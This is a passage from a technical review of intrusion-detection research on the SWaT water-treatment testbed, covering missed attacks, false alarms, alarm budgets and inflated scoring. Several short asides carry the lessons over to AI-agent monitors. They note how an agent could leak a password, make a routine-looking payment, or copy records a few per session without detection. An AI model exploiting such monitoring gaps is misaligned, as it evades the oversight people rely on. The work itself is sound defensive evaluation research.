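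SWaT's attackers also made detection easier than it might be elsewhere. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) point out that when the attackers changed the plant's state with a false command, they usually did nothing to hide the change. All these figures come from attackers who did not adapt to the detector, and recall falls when attackers do adapt.

### Two detectors that missed different attacks

Inoue and colleagues tested their neural network and one-class support vector machine (SVM) on the same 36 attacks. For each attack, they report the share of seconds the network flagged and the share of four-second windows the SVM flagged.

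The network missed 23 attacks entirely and the SVM missed 16, including 15 that both missed. Over the whole recording, however, the network's recall was 68% and the SVM's was 70%, largely because both flagged 94% of one attack that lasted nine and a half hours.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Flagged by network | Flagged by SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Set AIT-504 to 255 | 85% | 85% |
| 39 | Set flow meter FIT-401 to 0.5 and AIT-502 to 140 | 94% | 0% |
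| 7 | Raised LIT-301 above its top alarm level | 0% | 89% |
| 32 | Raised LIT-301 above its top alarm level | 0% | 91% |
| 33 | Raised LIT-101 above its high mark | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | Lowered LIT-301 by 1 mm a second | 0% | 0% |
| 41 | Lowered LIT-301 by 0.5 mm a second | 0% | 36% |
| 34 | Turned pump P-101 off | 0% | 0% |

The network usually caught attacks that held a sensor at a constant abnormal value. It missed gradual changes and abnormal movements of pumps and valves, and had trouble with values outside the normal range. Inoue and colleagues found the SVM's behaviour harder to describe. The SVM was better than the network at detecting out-of-range values, as in attacks 7 and 32, but it missed attacks 31 and 33, which also pushed a tank level past one of its marks. It also missed attack 39 entirely, although the network flagged nearly all of it.

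Very small percentages in these results don't count as detections. For instance, the SVM flagged 3.5% of attack 4, which left no trace. It also flagged about 0.8% of the windows without an attack, so we should expect a few flags to coincide with attacks by chance.

Of the 15 attacks that both detectors missed, nine tampered only with pumps or valves. Three of these (attacks 13, 14 and 29) had no visible effect, but the other six point to a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues classify 19 of the 36 SWaT attacks as tampering with actuators, 6 as tampering with sensors that have a fixed relationship to an actuator, and 11 as tampering with other sensors. A detector that can't determine whether a pump should be on is therefore poorly suited to more than half of the attacks.

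The long attack that both detectors caught also targeted an actuator, pump P-302. The detectors may have reacted to the attack's effects instead of to the pump itself. In Kim and colleagues' results for that attack, the largest errors were on a flow meter and a chemical sensor further along the process.

Inoue and colleagues suggest that detecting abnormal actuator movements may require taking the controllers' logic into account. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a program that recovers the logic, as formulas, from the log of normal operation. One formula predicts from sensor readings whether dosing pump P-205 should be on. When attackers switched the pump off, its recorded state no longer matched the prediction. The resulting detector caught 72% of attack seconds. All but one of the neural detectors in their comparison caught between 56% and 64%, and the remaining one flagged almost everything.

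TABOR, a detector that learns how sensors and actuators depend on one another, had nearly the opposite pattern of detections to the SVM. In Kravchik and Shabtai's comparison, it flagged 99% of attack 34, which turned P-101 off, and 93% of attack 2, which turned on the backup pump P-102. Both of Inoue and colleagues' detectors missed these attacks. But TABOR flagged nothing in attacks 7 and 32, which the SVM caught easily. Running TABOR and the SVM together would have covered more attacks, but it would also have produced both sets of false alarms.

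### Attacks with no footprint in the recorded data

*Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 18 of the original 41 attacks as having no observable influence on the process. Some of those 18 must still have been detectable, because Kim and colleagues caught 29 attacks and only 23 fall outside that group. A faked reading can appear in the log even if the plant never reacts to it. The number of attacks a detector can catch therefore depends on what the log records as well as on what happens to the water.

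Which attacks a detector misses also depends on which tags engineers keep. Fährmann and colleagues removed 15 of SWaT's 51 tags, including AIT-202, AIT-402, AIT-502 and AIT-504, because their values were distributed differently in the normal and attack recordings. Attacks 6, 19, 20 and 38 tampered only with those four sensors, so the detector could catch them only if the false readings also disturbed one of the remaining tags. Removing unstable tags is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it makes some attacks harder to detect, and an overall recall figure doesn't show this.

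Some attacks affect the network much more than the physical process. *IPAL* (2021) compares detectors on a different dataset, which includes physical attacks, network scans and attempts to flood devices with traffic. The two detectors that monitored physical readings caught seven and nine attacks, but missed most of the network attacks that weren't aimed directly at the physical process. Detectors that monitored the timing or sequence of messages caught all but one of the flooding attacks.

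Adding network data at SWaT has had mixed results. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, argue that a forged water level may look normal in the readings while the network traffic carrying it looks unusual. Their detector combined the readings with counts of packets sent and received. Its false-positive rate was 3%, compared with 11–14% for nine other detectors, but its recall was 85%, compared with over 99% for the others. They give no results for individual attacks, so it is unclear whether the network data revealed any that the readings alone did not.

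The network also carries more detail than the log. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that SWaT's historian polls five of the controllers about every 0.3 seconds and the sixth about every 0.05 seconds. The dataset keeps only one record a second, so it could miss a very brief change.

We infer that an agent could reveal a password in its answer to a user without leaving a trace in a log that contains only tool calls.

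### Changes within the normal range

In attack 26, the attackers set the reading of LIT-301 to 801 mm and kept pump P-101 running. Zhou and colleagues found that LIT-301 stayed between 780 and 1,020 mm in the training data, so a simple range check would not have flagged the false value. Both of Inoue and colleagues' detectors missed the attack. Kim and colleagues' model for stage 3, where the sensor is, scored only 0.25, but they still caught the attack, evidently because their stage 1 model reacted to the pumps.

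Zhou and colleagues' formulas don't cover the 11 attacks on sensors with no fixed relationship to an actuator. For these attacks, they check whether the sensor's readings fall within the range in the training data, so an attacker who stays inside that range would get past their method too.

The extreme case is an attack that puts the plant in a state it already occupies. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) used a program to extract new attack rules from SWaT's attack data, then checked them against normal data and the running plant. It noted that the plant was already operating as some of the rules described, including one with two pumps off, a valve closed and very little flow. Readings alone could not distinguish that "attack" from an ordinary pause.

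Small changes can also disappear in a sensor's noise. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that three of 15 attacks at WADI, a water distribution testbed that extends SWaT, changed the readings by less than one standard deviation of normal noise. The researchers say this limits the recall of any detector trained without labelled attacks.

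A comparable case for an AI agent, again an inference, would be a payment of an ordinary amount to the attacker's account, made with a tool the agent uses every day.

### Slow changes

Three SWaT attacks changed a tank reading gradually. Attack 3 raised LIT-101 by 1 mm a second, attack 16 lowered LIT-301 by 1 mm a second, and attack 41 lowered it by 0.5 mm a second. Inoue and colleagues' network missed all three, and so did TABOR. The SVM caught part of attack 41, even though it was the slowest of the three. In such attacks, a model that mostly copies the last reading is wrong by a millimetre or less.

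However, slow attacks are not always hard to catch. Kim and colleagues' detector gave attacks 16 and 41 the maximum score and attack 3 a score of 0.65. Kravchik and Shabtai's network caught all three in nearly every run. They had added each reading's rate of change to the network's input, which improved results slightly overall and may have helped with these attacks. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* also stresses memory. In its comparison, principal component analysis had a precision of 0.852 but a recall of 0.528, because it caught steady deviations and missed gradual attacks.

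By inference, an agent that copied out a few customer records in each session could stay unnoticed if the detector judged every session separately.

### Relations that never appeared in training

Attack 35 shows how a gap in the training data can hide a serious fault. According to the dataset's attack list, it turned off pump P-101 and kept its backup, P-102, off too. Shortly before, in attack 34, only P-101 was shut off, and P-102 came on. That set off a clear alarm because P-102 never ran in training and Kim and colleagues' model always forecast it to be off. Keeping P-102 off in attack 35 matched that forecast.

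In attack 35 the same forecast was correct because the backup stayed off. The backup therefore added nothing to the error, although its failure to start was the strangest part of the attack. As a result, attack 34 looked more suspicious than attack 35, even though the backup worked as designed in attack 34.

Kim and colleagues' stage 1 model scored attack 35 at only 0.20. Their stage 3 model detected it with a score of 0.45, presumably because water was no longer arriving there. Other detectors also did poorly. Both of Inoue and colleagues' detectors missed the attack, TABOR flagged 26% of the attack's records, and Kravchik and Shabtai's network apparently detected it in one of five runs.

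More days of the same normal operation would not have helped. Operators would have had to stop P-101 during the recording so that the backup took over, or write the relationship into the detector by hand. This suggests that if every request for approval in an agent's training traces had been granted, a detector could not learn from them that the agent should stop after a refusal.

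## False alarms at SWaT and other plants

Kim and colleagues' detector raised 67 false alarms in the 5.2 days of SWaT's attack recording, or about 13 a day. The researchers traced these alarms to their causes and found that only five, roughly one a day, had no connection with an attack. Four of the five involved a dosing pump that had never changed state in the training data.

### From 67 alarms to five

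Many of the 67 alarms overlapped in time, and removing the duplicates left 20. Some of these came in pairs, one when the error rose and another when it fell. Counting each pair as one alarm left 13.

| Model | Alarms without overlaps | Independent alarms | Attack on another stage | Plant settling after an attack | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
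| Stage 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Six of the 13 count as false only because the attackers had tampered with a different stage. In attack 32, for example, they faked the tank level in stage 3, and the stage 1 model raised an alarm about the inlet valve MV-101. This is to be expected, because water and control signals pass between the stages. An operator would probably have wanted the alarm, even though it pointed to the wrong part of the plant. Kim and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent. They count attack 35, on the stage 1 pumps, as detected because the stage 3 model reacted to it.

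Two more alarms came while the plant was still settling after attacks 26 and 33, too late to count as detections under the 15-minute allowance.

Kim and colleagues report five unexplained alarms in stage 2 in their summary table, but four in their text and in their detailed list of alarms, where they link the fifth to attack 16. The detailed list is better evidence, but that link looks doubtful because the alarm began at 11:12 p.m., more than eight hours after an alarm they link to attack 17, which came after attack 16. If the link is wrong, the overall total rises from five unexplained alarms to six, still close to one a day.

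Five alarms are too few to establish a reliable rate. If they had occurred independently, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 2.2 a day, but they were clustered. All four stage 2 alarms fell within six hours, between 7:18 p.m. on 29 December and 1:15 a.m. the next morning. The stage 1 alarm followed on the afternoon of 30 December, and the remaining three days or so had none. An operator would therefore have faced most of the alarms in a single night, which a daily average doesn't show.

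### The pump that had never changed state

Pump P-201, which adds salt to the water in stage 2, is among the tags behind all four alarms. It kept the same state throughout the normal recording, and Kim and colleagues suspect that their model therefore treated any change in it as an attack. The min-max scaling described earlier also fails for such a tag, because its training minimum and maximum are equal and the formula divides by zero. The software has to substitute some other range, and there is no way to tell from the data how large a change would be normal.

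The pump's activity then altered the salt content of the water, and the fourth alarm involved AIT-201, the sensor that measures salt. The lasting rise in AIT-201's error began after that alarm, and the error on AIT-203, a sensor for another dosing chemical, rose too. Kim and colleagues think the pumps had moved the plant into a new but normal state.

A detector with a fixed threshold might have raised alarms continuously from then on, but Kim and colleagues' rule stopped raising them once the higher error became usual. The detector probably became less sensitive as a result, because a later attack on stage 2 would have had to raise the error to more than six times its new level to trigger an alarm. The three days without alarms are therefore weak evidence that the model was working well again.

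Engineers could drop such pumps from the data, as Ozbek and colleagues did, but they would lose evidence such as the first start of the backup pump P-102, which exposed attack 34. In both cases, the model's input shows a pump doing something for the first time.

This suggests that when an AI agent first calls an unfamiliar tool, the data the tool returns could make the following steps look abnormal too.

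### False alarms in Raman and colleagues' tests

Raman and colleagues tried four standard normal-only detectors on data from SWaT and found that a large share of their alerts were false:

- 64.21% for PCA
- 56.32% for a one-class SVM
- 48.71% for an isolation forest, which looks for records that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest
- 34.87% for nearest neighbours, which measures how far a record lies from the most similar training records

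They call these levels unacceptable, and blame the large number of interacting tags and the difficulty of tuning the detectors on so much data.

These figures are shares of alerts, not false-positive rates, so the SVM's precision was about 44%. They can't be converted into alarms per day without the number of alerts.

These results also don't show how well each type of model performs in general, because results for the same type vary between studies. Inoue and colleagues' SVM, also at SWaT, flagged about 0.8% of normal windows and had a recall of 70%. With attacks making up 12% of the recording, about 8% of its flags would be false, compared with 56% for Raman and colleagues' SVM. Kravchik and Shabtai got one of their best results with PCA, which did worst of the four models compared here.

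Raman and colleagues had much better results with a narrower design. They built a separate neural network for each flow meter and water level sensor to predict that sensor's next reading from its past readings, then used CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. This detected about 99.91% of the anomalies affecting those sensors, with no false alarms.

None of the predictors monitors a dosing pump or a chemical sensor, which probably explains part of the improvement. P-201 could therefore have started without setting off an alarm. Each sensor has its own model, so an alarm also identifies the sensor concerned.

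But the 99.91% isn't directly comparable with the results of the four broader detectors, because it covers only attacks on flow and level sensors. The method works only for readings that vary continuously, which excludes pumps and valves. Zhou and colleagues count these as the targets of more than half of SWaT's attacks. Raman and colleagues add that the predictors miss stealthy attacks because they don't model how components interact. For example, a predictor that can't check whether the inlet valve is open would classify a faked tank level as normal if it rose at a believable speed.

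In the same paper, one autoencoder for each stage did better than three autoencoders covering groups of stages, or a single one for the whole plant. Two other detectors, which used the plant's engineering diagrams to decide which sensors and actuators to model together, were more accurate still. Someone with access to the design therefore has another way to improve a detector besides narrowing its scope. Some detectors use more knowledge of the plant by checking rules taken directly from its physics. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that two of these raised no false alarms during normal operation at SWaT, but cautions that such checks can still produce false alarms.

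### False alarms on a running plant

Raman and colleagues also ran detectors on SWaT while it was operating, which exposed problems that tests on a fixed recording can't reveal. One detector, AICrit, had learned from the 2015 data that the level in tank T401 stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an event in 2020, the tank operated between 250 and 1,000 mm. Nothing was wrong, but AICrit raised alarms because the level was outside the range it had learned.

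Wear also caused false alarms. In 2015 the valve MV-101 took seven to nine seconds to open or close. Five years later it took 12 to 15 seconds, so the flow through it no longer changed when AICrit predicted it would. An engineer might want to know that a valve is slowing down, but that is a maintenance problem, not an attack. Raman and colleagues recommend monitoring components for such changes and reporting them to operators separately.

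Lost network packets, delays and human error can also corrupt individual readings. The group added a filter between the historian and the detector to discard packets with invalid contents. Their detector also requires a mismatch to last for a minimum time before raising an alarm, as Kravchik and Shabtai's does.

Raman and colleagues also argue that researchers should report how long detection takes, as well as detection and false-alarm rates. In their tests of stealthy attacks on the running plant, forecasting models combined with CUSUM were the fastest of the methods compared and could detect attacks in under nine seconds.

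### Converting a rate into alarms a day

A false-positive rate of 1% can mean one false alarm a day or several hundred, depending on how often the detector makes a decision and whether the software groups consecutive alarms. The table shows the number of false alarms a day if each false positive raises a separate alarm.

| One decision covers | Decisions a day | False alarms at 1% | False alarms at 0.1% |
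|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 86,400 | 864 | 86 |
| Four seconds | 21,600 | 216 | 22 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 29 | 3 |
| 100 seconds | 864 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten minutes | 144 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The figures for windows assume no overlap, but Kim and colleagues use overlapping windows, so each of their models still makes about 86,400 forecasts a day.

In practice, false alarms tend to last for a while, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on how they are grouped. The five unexplained alarms at SWaT consisted of eight bursts totaling 1,501 seconds, or about 0.38% of the time outside attacks. Counting each second as an alarm would give 328 a day and make the detector seem unusable, while grouping the seconds into incidents gives about one a day.

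Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, starts from the number of alarms a control room could handle. It compares 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Most of the detectors make one decision every 30 seconds, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows about three false alarms a day. The LSTM detector produces only about one score for every 20 from the others, so at the same rate it would raise roughly one false alarm a week. Detectors with the same false-positive rate can therefore create different amounts of work for the operator.

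Blakely added nine kinds of simulated attack to recordings from the sodium facility. At the 0.1% rate and moderate severity, the best of four classical detectors, including PCA and isolation forest, flagged nearly every affected reading in seven of the nine. The better of the two neural detectors never flagged more than 12%. On the simulator, the neural detectors flagged at least 79% of affected readings for three of the seven attacks tested there.

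The true rate may be higher than three false alarms a day, because Blakely set the thresholds on data also used to train the detectors. The facility also ran steadily for almost the whole recording, which favours simple models. Blakely expects complex models to do better than simple ones in plants that often start up, shut down or change product.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study covers 118 production machines whose operations vary in order and length. Six types of autoencoder had average F1 scores between 0.853 and 0.991, while an isolation forest averaged 0.120. The isolation forest raised no false alarms in the trials where it detected anything, but found at most four of 22 abnormal production runs.

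The autoencoders' scores are a best case because Krasnikov and colleagues chose each threshold using the same 46 labelled runs on which they measured performance. Nearly half of those runs were abnormal, a far higher share than in a working factory, so the scores are a poor guide to the number of false alarms in daily use.

### How many alarms operators can handle

Control-room guidelines set targets for alarms from all sources combined. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, one operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term, or 288 a day. In Chemical Processing's *Unlocking Effective Alarm Management*, a specialist gives six an hour as the target for steady operation, but warns against treating it as a hard limit on workload.

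If the target is 144 alarms a day, a detector that raises three false alarms a day would add about 2%. A detector that raises 29 would add 20%, and one that raises 864 would produce six times the target alone.

Many control rooms have little capacity for more alarms. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes a refinery where operators routinely faced floods of alarms and some alarms stayed on permanently during normal operation. A cut of more than 95% brought the refinery within the guidelines, so it previously had more than 20 times as many alarms. The article is a success story about a vendor's software and gives no alarm counts.

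More detailed figures come from ships, whose engine rooms have similar alarm systems. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analyses more than 40 million alarm events from 11 vessels. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, and that cruise ships had up to 2,600 a day.

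Crews considered fewer than 10% of the alarms worth acting on, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026). Engineers commonly silenced alarms without acknowledging them, which prevents them from sounding again even if the fault becomes serious. Frequent false alarms can therefore cause operators to miss real ones. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear power plant operators, links false alarms to stress because operators have to work harder to judge whether each signal is real.

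These figures are for ordinary alarms, such as a high tank level, not for detectors trained only on normal operation. There is little experience with such detectors. Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and note that plants do not commonly use AI-based attack detection. Their earlier poster (2024) lists technical capability, regulation and low trust as obstacles.

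An alarm from such a detector probably also takes longer to deal with. An operator who gets a high-level alarm knows which tank to check, but Raman and colleagues point out that most detectors can't indicate where the problem is or whether it is a fault or an attack. At 29 false alarms a day, a new one would arrive about every 50 minutes, possibly before the operator had finished investigating the last.

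Lloyd's Register estimates that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms on the ships could reduce the total by nearly 40%. One cruise ship cut its alarms by almost half in six months by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valve installations and tuning existing equipment. At SWaT, a training record that included P-201 in normal use might have prevented four of the five unexplained alarms.

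## How scoring rules and tuning change the reported results

A program that flags seconds at random can get an F1 score of 0.01 or 0.98 on the same data, depending on how researchers count its hits. Published SWaT results use several counting rules. Many also depend on thresholds and other settings that researchers chose using the attack recording. A plant that has never recorded an attack could not choose its settings this way.

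### Counting every second

Point-based F1 treats each second of the log as a separate case, so a long attack counts for more than a short one. In the SWaT data, the nine-and-a-half-hour attack on pump P-302 accounts for over 60% of the attack seconds. A detector that flagged this attack from start to finish, missed the other 35 and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of about 0.77.

Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, gives an invented example of two detectors that each catch one of two attacks and raise one false alarm. But their point-based F1 scores are 0.31 and 0.50, because the second detector reacts earlier and flags more of the attack. With a newer measure that gives every attack equal weight, the scores are closer, at 0.43 and 0.49.

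### Point adjustment

Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any second of an attack gets credit for every second of it. Researchers then calculate F1 over seconds as before. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022; not the Kim group that built the SWaT detector) traces the rule to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues, who reasoned that one alert during an incident is enough for operators to act. Point adjustment became a standard step, and some later papers reported only adjusted scores.

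Suppose a log covers 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, and includes 12 attacks of 1,000 seconds each, so that attacks make up 12% of the log, as they do at SWaT. A program that flags 0.5% of the seconds at random, without using the readings, flags on average 60 attack seconds and 440 normal ones.

The chance that the detector misses every second of a given attack is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. It therefore flags at least one second of almost every attack, and the adjustment raises the number of seconds counted as correct from 60 to about 11,920.

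| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds credited | 60 | 11,920 |
| Normal seconds flagged | 440 | 440 |
| Precision | 12% | 96% |
| Recall | 0.5% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Precision rises along with recall because the rule groups attack seconds together but leaves normal seconds separate. If the rule also divided normal time into 1,000-second blocks and counted a block as flagged after a single alarm, the program would flag 99% of those blocks too, and its precision would fall back to 12%. This suggests that a test of AI agents avoids this particular distortion if it scores every session as a whole, hijacked or not.

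The adjustment also has a large effect on detectors that do use the readings. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

### Random scores against trained detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues compared random scores with seven trained detectors, mostly using the best results that other researchers had reported. They also tested an untrained network with random weights. The table shows three of the seven detectors.

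| Method | Adjusted F1 on SWaT | Unadjusted F1 on SWaT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| GDN (learns which sensors are related) | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| USAD (two autoencoders) | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| DAGMM (autoencoder with a statistical model) | 0.853 | 0.550 |

The random scores beat all seven detectors with adjustment but did much worse than any of them without it. Their unadjusted F1 of 0.216 is higher than the 0.01 in the worked example because the researchers used the threshold that gave each method its best F1, which for random scores means flagging nearly everything.

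The untrained network's result is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on point adjustment. The network's output stays close to zero whatever the input, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the readings. This is enough to detect an attack that pushes a sensor far above its usual values. Only GDN and USAD scored higher on SWaT, and USAD's lead was 0.002. GDN had a clearer advantage on WADI, the water distribution testbed, where it scored 0.57 and the untrained network scored 0.33. The other six detectors scored lower than the untrained network on WADI.

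Adjustment inflates scores less when anomalies are short. In a dataset from computer servers, anomalies lasted 90 time steps on average. Random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.804 on this dataset, and three of the seven trained detectors scored higher.

Researchers can correct a score for chance by subtracting what a random detector would get and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the general formula:

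corrected score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

Applied to the unadjusted SWaT results, this gives 0.76 for GDN and 0.73 for the untrained network. GDN's adjusted score becomes negative.

### Range-based scoring

Range-based scoring treats an attack as one continuous stretch of time and gives each attack equal weight, whether it lasts two minutes or nine hours. Recall can depend on whether any alarm overlaps the attack, how much of the attack the alarms cover, which part they cover, and whether they form one block or many fragments. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) considers this approach fairly robust and point adjustment too forgiving, partly because point adjustment ignores delays.

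Range-based precision measures how much of each alarm falls inside an attack. The random program raises isolated one-second alarms, and only 12% of them fall inside an attack, so its precision stays at 12%. Even if recall required only one overlapping alarm per attack, the program's F1 would be about 0.21.

Researchers choose how much weight to give each part of a range-based score. They can, for instance, reward early detection or penalise fragmented alarms. Two such scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

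The choice between point-based and range-based scoring can change which detector looks best. In 2022 Fung, Srinarasi and colleagues compared published designs for industrial detectors based on reconstruction error, and the two kinds of F1 score led them to different conclusions about which detection strategies were best. They prefer range-based measures because these can reflect what a plant needs, such as fewer false alarms or faster detection. They also found that the type of neural network made little difference and that many published models were larger than necessary.

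Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports a similar result from RWTH Aachen University. Researchers there compared ways of converting continuous readings, such as tank levels, into a few discrete states. One method had the best accuracy, another the best recall, and a third the best scores on measures that combined detection with timing. Buyers of commercial detectors usually can't tell which measure the vendor optimised.

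Kim, Choi and colleagues propose a compromise called PA%K, which gives credit for a whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it. They calculated F1 on SWaT for values of K from 0 to 100 and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for randomly generated anomaly scores.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 replacements for point adjustment on 250 recordings, each with a single anomaly. A single run of random scores rarely came close to a real detector under any of them, but the results were very different when Lyu kept only the best of several random runs. Under affiliation F1, which is based on the distance between alarms and anomalies, the best of three random runs reached 90% of the top real detector's score on a quarter of the recordings. The best of 41 runs reached that level on 98% of the recordings under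 affiliation F1, 60% under AUROC, and only 6% under range-based F1.

Lyu attributes the AUROC result partly to each recording having only one short anomaly. Results on SWaT, which has three dozen attacks, should therefore depend less on luck. But the number of runs still matters on SWaT, because Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 network apparently detected some attacks in only one run out of five.

### When one alarm is enough

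Point adjustment is sound in one respect, because an operator needs one alarm to start investigating a tank, not another every second. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) defends it on these grounds, as closer to how people use real-time detectors. For SWaT, Wolsing also accepts that one detection during an attack can be enough.

Labels for individual seconds can also be misleading. Kim, Choi and colleagues found stretches of SWaT labelled as attacks that looked more like normal operation than like other attacks. A good detector would not flag those stretches, which would lower its recall. Its precision would also fall if it kept flagging a tank that was still settling after an attack, because the dataset labels that period as normal. Unadjusted F1 can therefore understate how useful a detector is.

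However, if several hundred seconds of attack count as one detection, each false alarm should also count as one event. The random program would then have 12 detections and 440 false alarms, one for every 200 seconds of normal operation. *TimeSeriesBench* describes an event-based adjustment that works roughly this way. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would also avoid the inflation. It recommends a composite F-score, which combines precision over seconds with the share of attacks detected. Either of these last two methods would give the random program an F1 of about 0.21.

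A single alarm is enough only if it comes in time, so some versions of adjustment give credit only for an alarm within a set period after the attack starts. With a 60-second limit, the random program would catch about a quarter of the attacks, although its adjusted precision would still be 88%. The limit would also affect real detectors. In attack 41, for example, Kim, Yun and Kim's detector had a high score only at the end.

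Their count of 29 detected attacks is lenient, but chance can't explain it. The 15-minute allowance gives an alarm 25 minutes to match a ten-minute attack. Even 20 randomly timed alarms a day would catch such an attack only about 29% of the time, whereas the detector caught 81% of attacks. They also list their false alarms, so readers can make this check, which an adjusted F1 alone wouldn't allow.

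### Sensitivity to settings

A detector has settings that engineers must choose before training, such as window length or how far a reading may go outside the normal range. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured how much these choices matter. They tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each of four detectors trained only on normal data. The tests used SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network. Wolsing's dissertation draws on the same experiments.

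The simplest detector, MinMax, learns the lowest and highest normal values of each sensor, widens that range by a margin and flags anything outside it. Its precision on SWaT ranged from 0.13 to 0.99 depending on its settings, but most combinations of settings worked well, with a median F1 of 0.80 and a best of 0.82. Only the margin had much effect, and once it was large enough, increasing it further changed little.

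TABOR was much harder to set up. Its best F1 on SWaT was 0.79, but the median was 0.15. Two of its seven settings affect each other, so engineers have to get both right at once. Reporting only the best result would make TABOR look almost as good as MinMax, but a plant choosing settings without attack data would be much more likely to succeed with MinMax. MinMax is an earlier design by some of the same researchers, but their results for it include thousands of combinations, not just favourable ones.

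The published results for a third detector, Invariant, look tuned. This detector searches the log for rules that always hold in normal operation.

| Dataset | Published recall | Median recall in the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| WADI | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Wolsing and colleagues infer that the original team optimised its settings. By contrast, the published F1 scores for MinMax, 0.78 on SWaT and 0.52 on WADI, were close to the medians.

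The fourth detector was a version of Kim, Yun and Kim's sequence-to-sequence network. It did poorly on SWaT even with the best settings found, although the original caught 29 of 36 attacks. The scoring rule may explain much of this. The original raises alarms mainly when an attack starts and ends, so it could raise none for most of the nine-and-a-half-hour attack. That gap doesn't lower its score when researchers count detected attacks, but lowers it a lot when they score every second. Wolsing and colleagues also tried far fewer combinations of settings for this network, only 231 on SWaT, because training it took so much computing time.

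The long attack complicates their test of how much training data a detector needs. MinMax's F1 on SWaT stayed high until they cut the normal log to less than about 40% of its length, then fell suddenly. They suggest that the score may have fallen just because the detector stopped catching that one attack.

### Transferring settings between plants

A plant without attack data could borrow settings that worked elsewhere and train the detector on its own normal log. Wolsing and colleagues tested this by taking each detector's ten best combinations of settings on one dataset and applying them to the other two. On average, the median F1 with borrowed settings was 0.18 below the best achievable, which was no better than choosing settings at random.

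Settings tuned on one dataset varied in how well they worked on another. Invariant's best settings for SWaT gave a median F1 of 0.35 on WADI, compared with 0.25 for random settings and 0.50 for the best. TABOR's settings from WADI gave 0.23 on SWaT, where the best settings gave 0.79. All three datasets come from water systems, so there is little reason to expect settings to transfer better between, say, a water plant and a power grid.

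These findings seem to conflict with the 2022 comparison by Fung, Srinarasi and colleagues, who found that performance did not depend closely on settings. Wolsing and colleagues suggest their result differs because they tested more varied detectors. They also object that the earlier team used attack samples to decide which settings to try.

### Tuning on the test data

A detector trained only on normal data can still benefit from information about the attacks. This is called leakage, and it most often comes from the choice of threshold. According to Kim, Choi and colleagues, researchers often set the threshold after examining the test data or simply report the one with the highest F1. Choosing the best threshold afterwards raises the unadjusted F1 of the random scores, which contain no information about the plant, from 0.01 in the worked example to about 0.22.

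Leakage can also occur before the detector calculates a score. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) compared the distribution of each tag's readings in the training and test recordings and used the result to choose which tags to keep. This removes tags whose normal behaviour changes in the test recording, which would probably have caused many false alarms. Operators of a running plant would discover such a change only when the alarms started.

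Scaling readings or residuals with averages from the test data causes the same problem. Inoue and colleagues' SVM reached an F score of almost 80% this way.

Some researchers disclose that they tuned on the test data, as Krasnikov and colleagues do in their 2026 study of production machines. Random splits also leak information about the test data, including in tests on agent traces. Wolsing warns that if researchers shuffle a log before dividing it, a detector trained on attacks has probably seen examples of every attack in the test set.

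### Which industrial results can be compared

Comparisons within one study are the most reliable, because the detectors usually share the same data and scoring rule. Kravchik and Shabtai, for example, compared PCA with their own autoencoder and found that PCA did slightly better. Even in such a comparison, a small lead may come from tuning one detector more carefully than the other.

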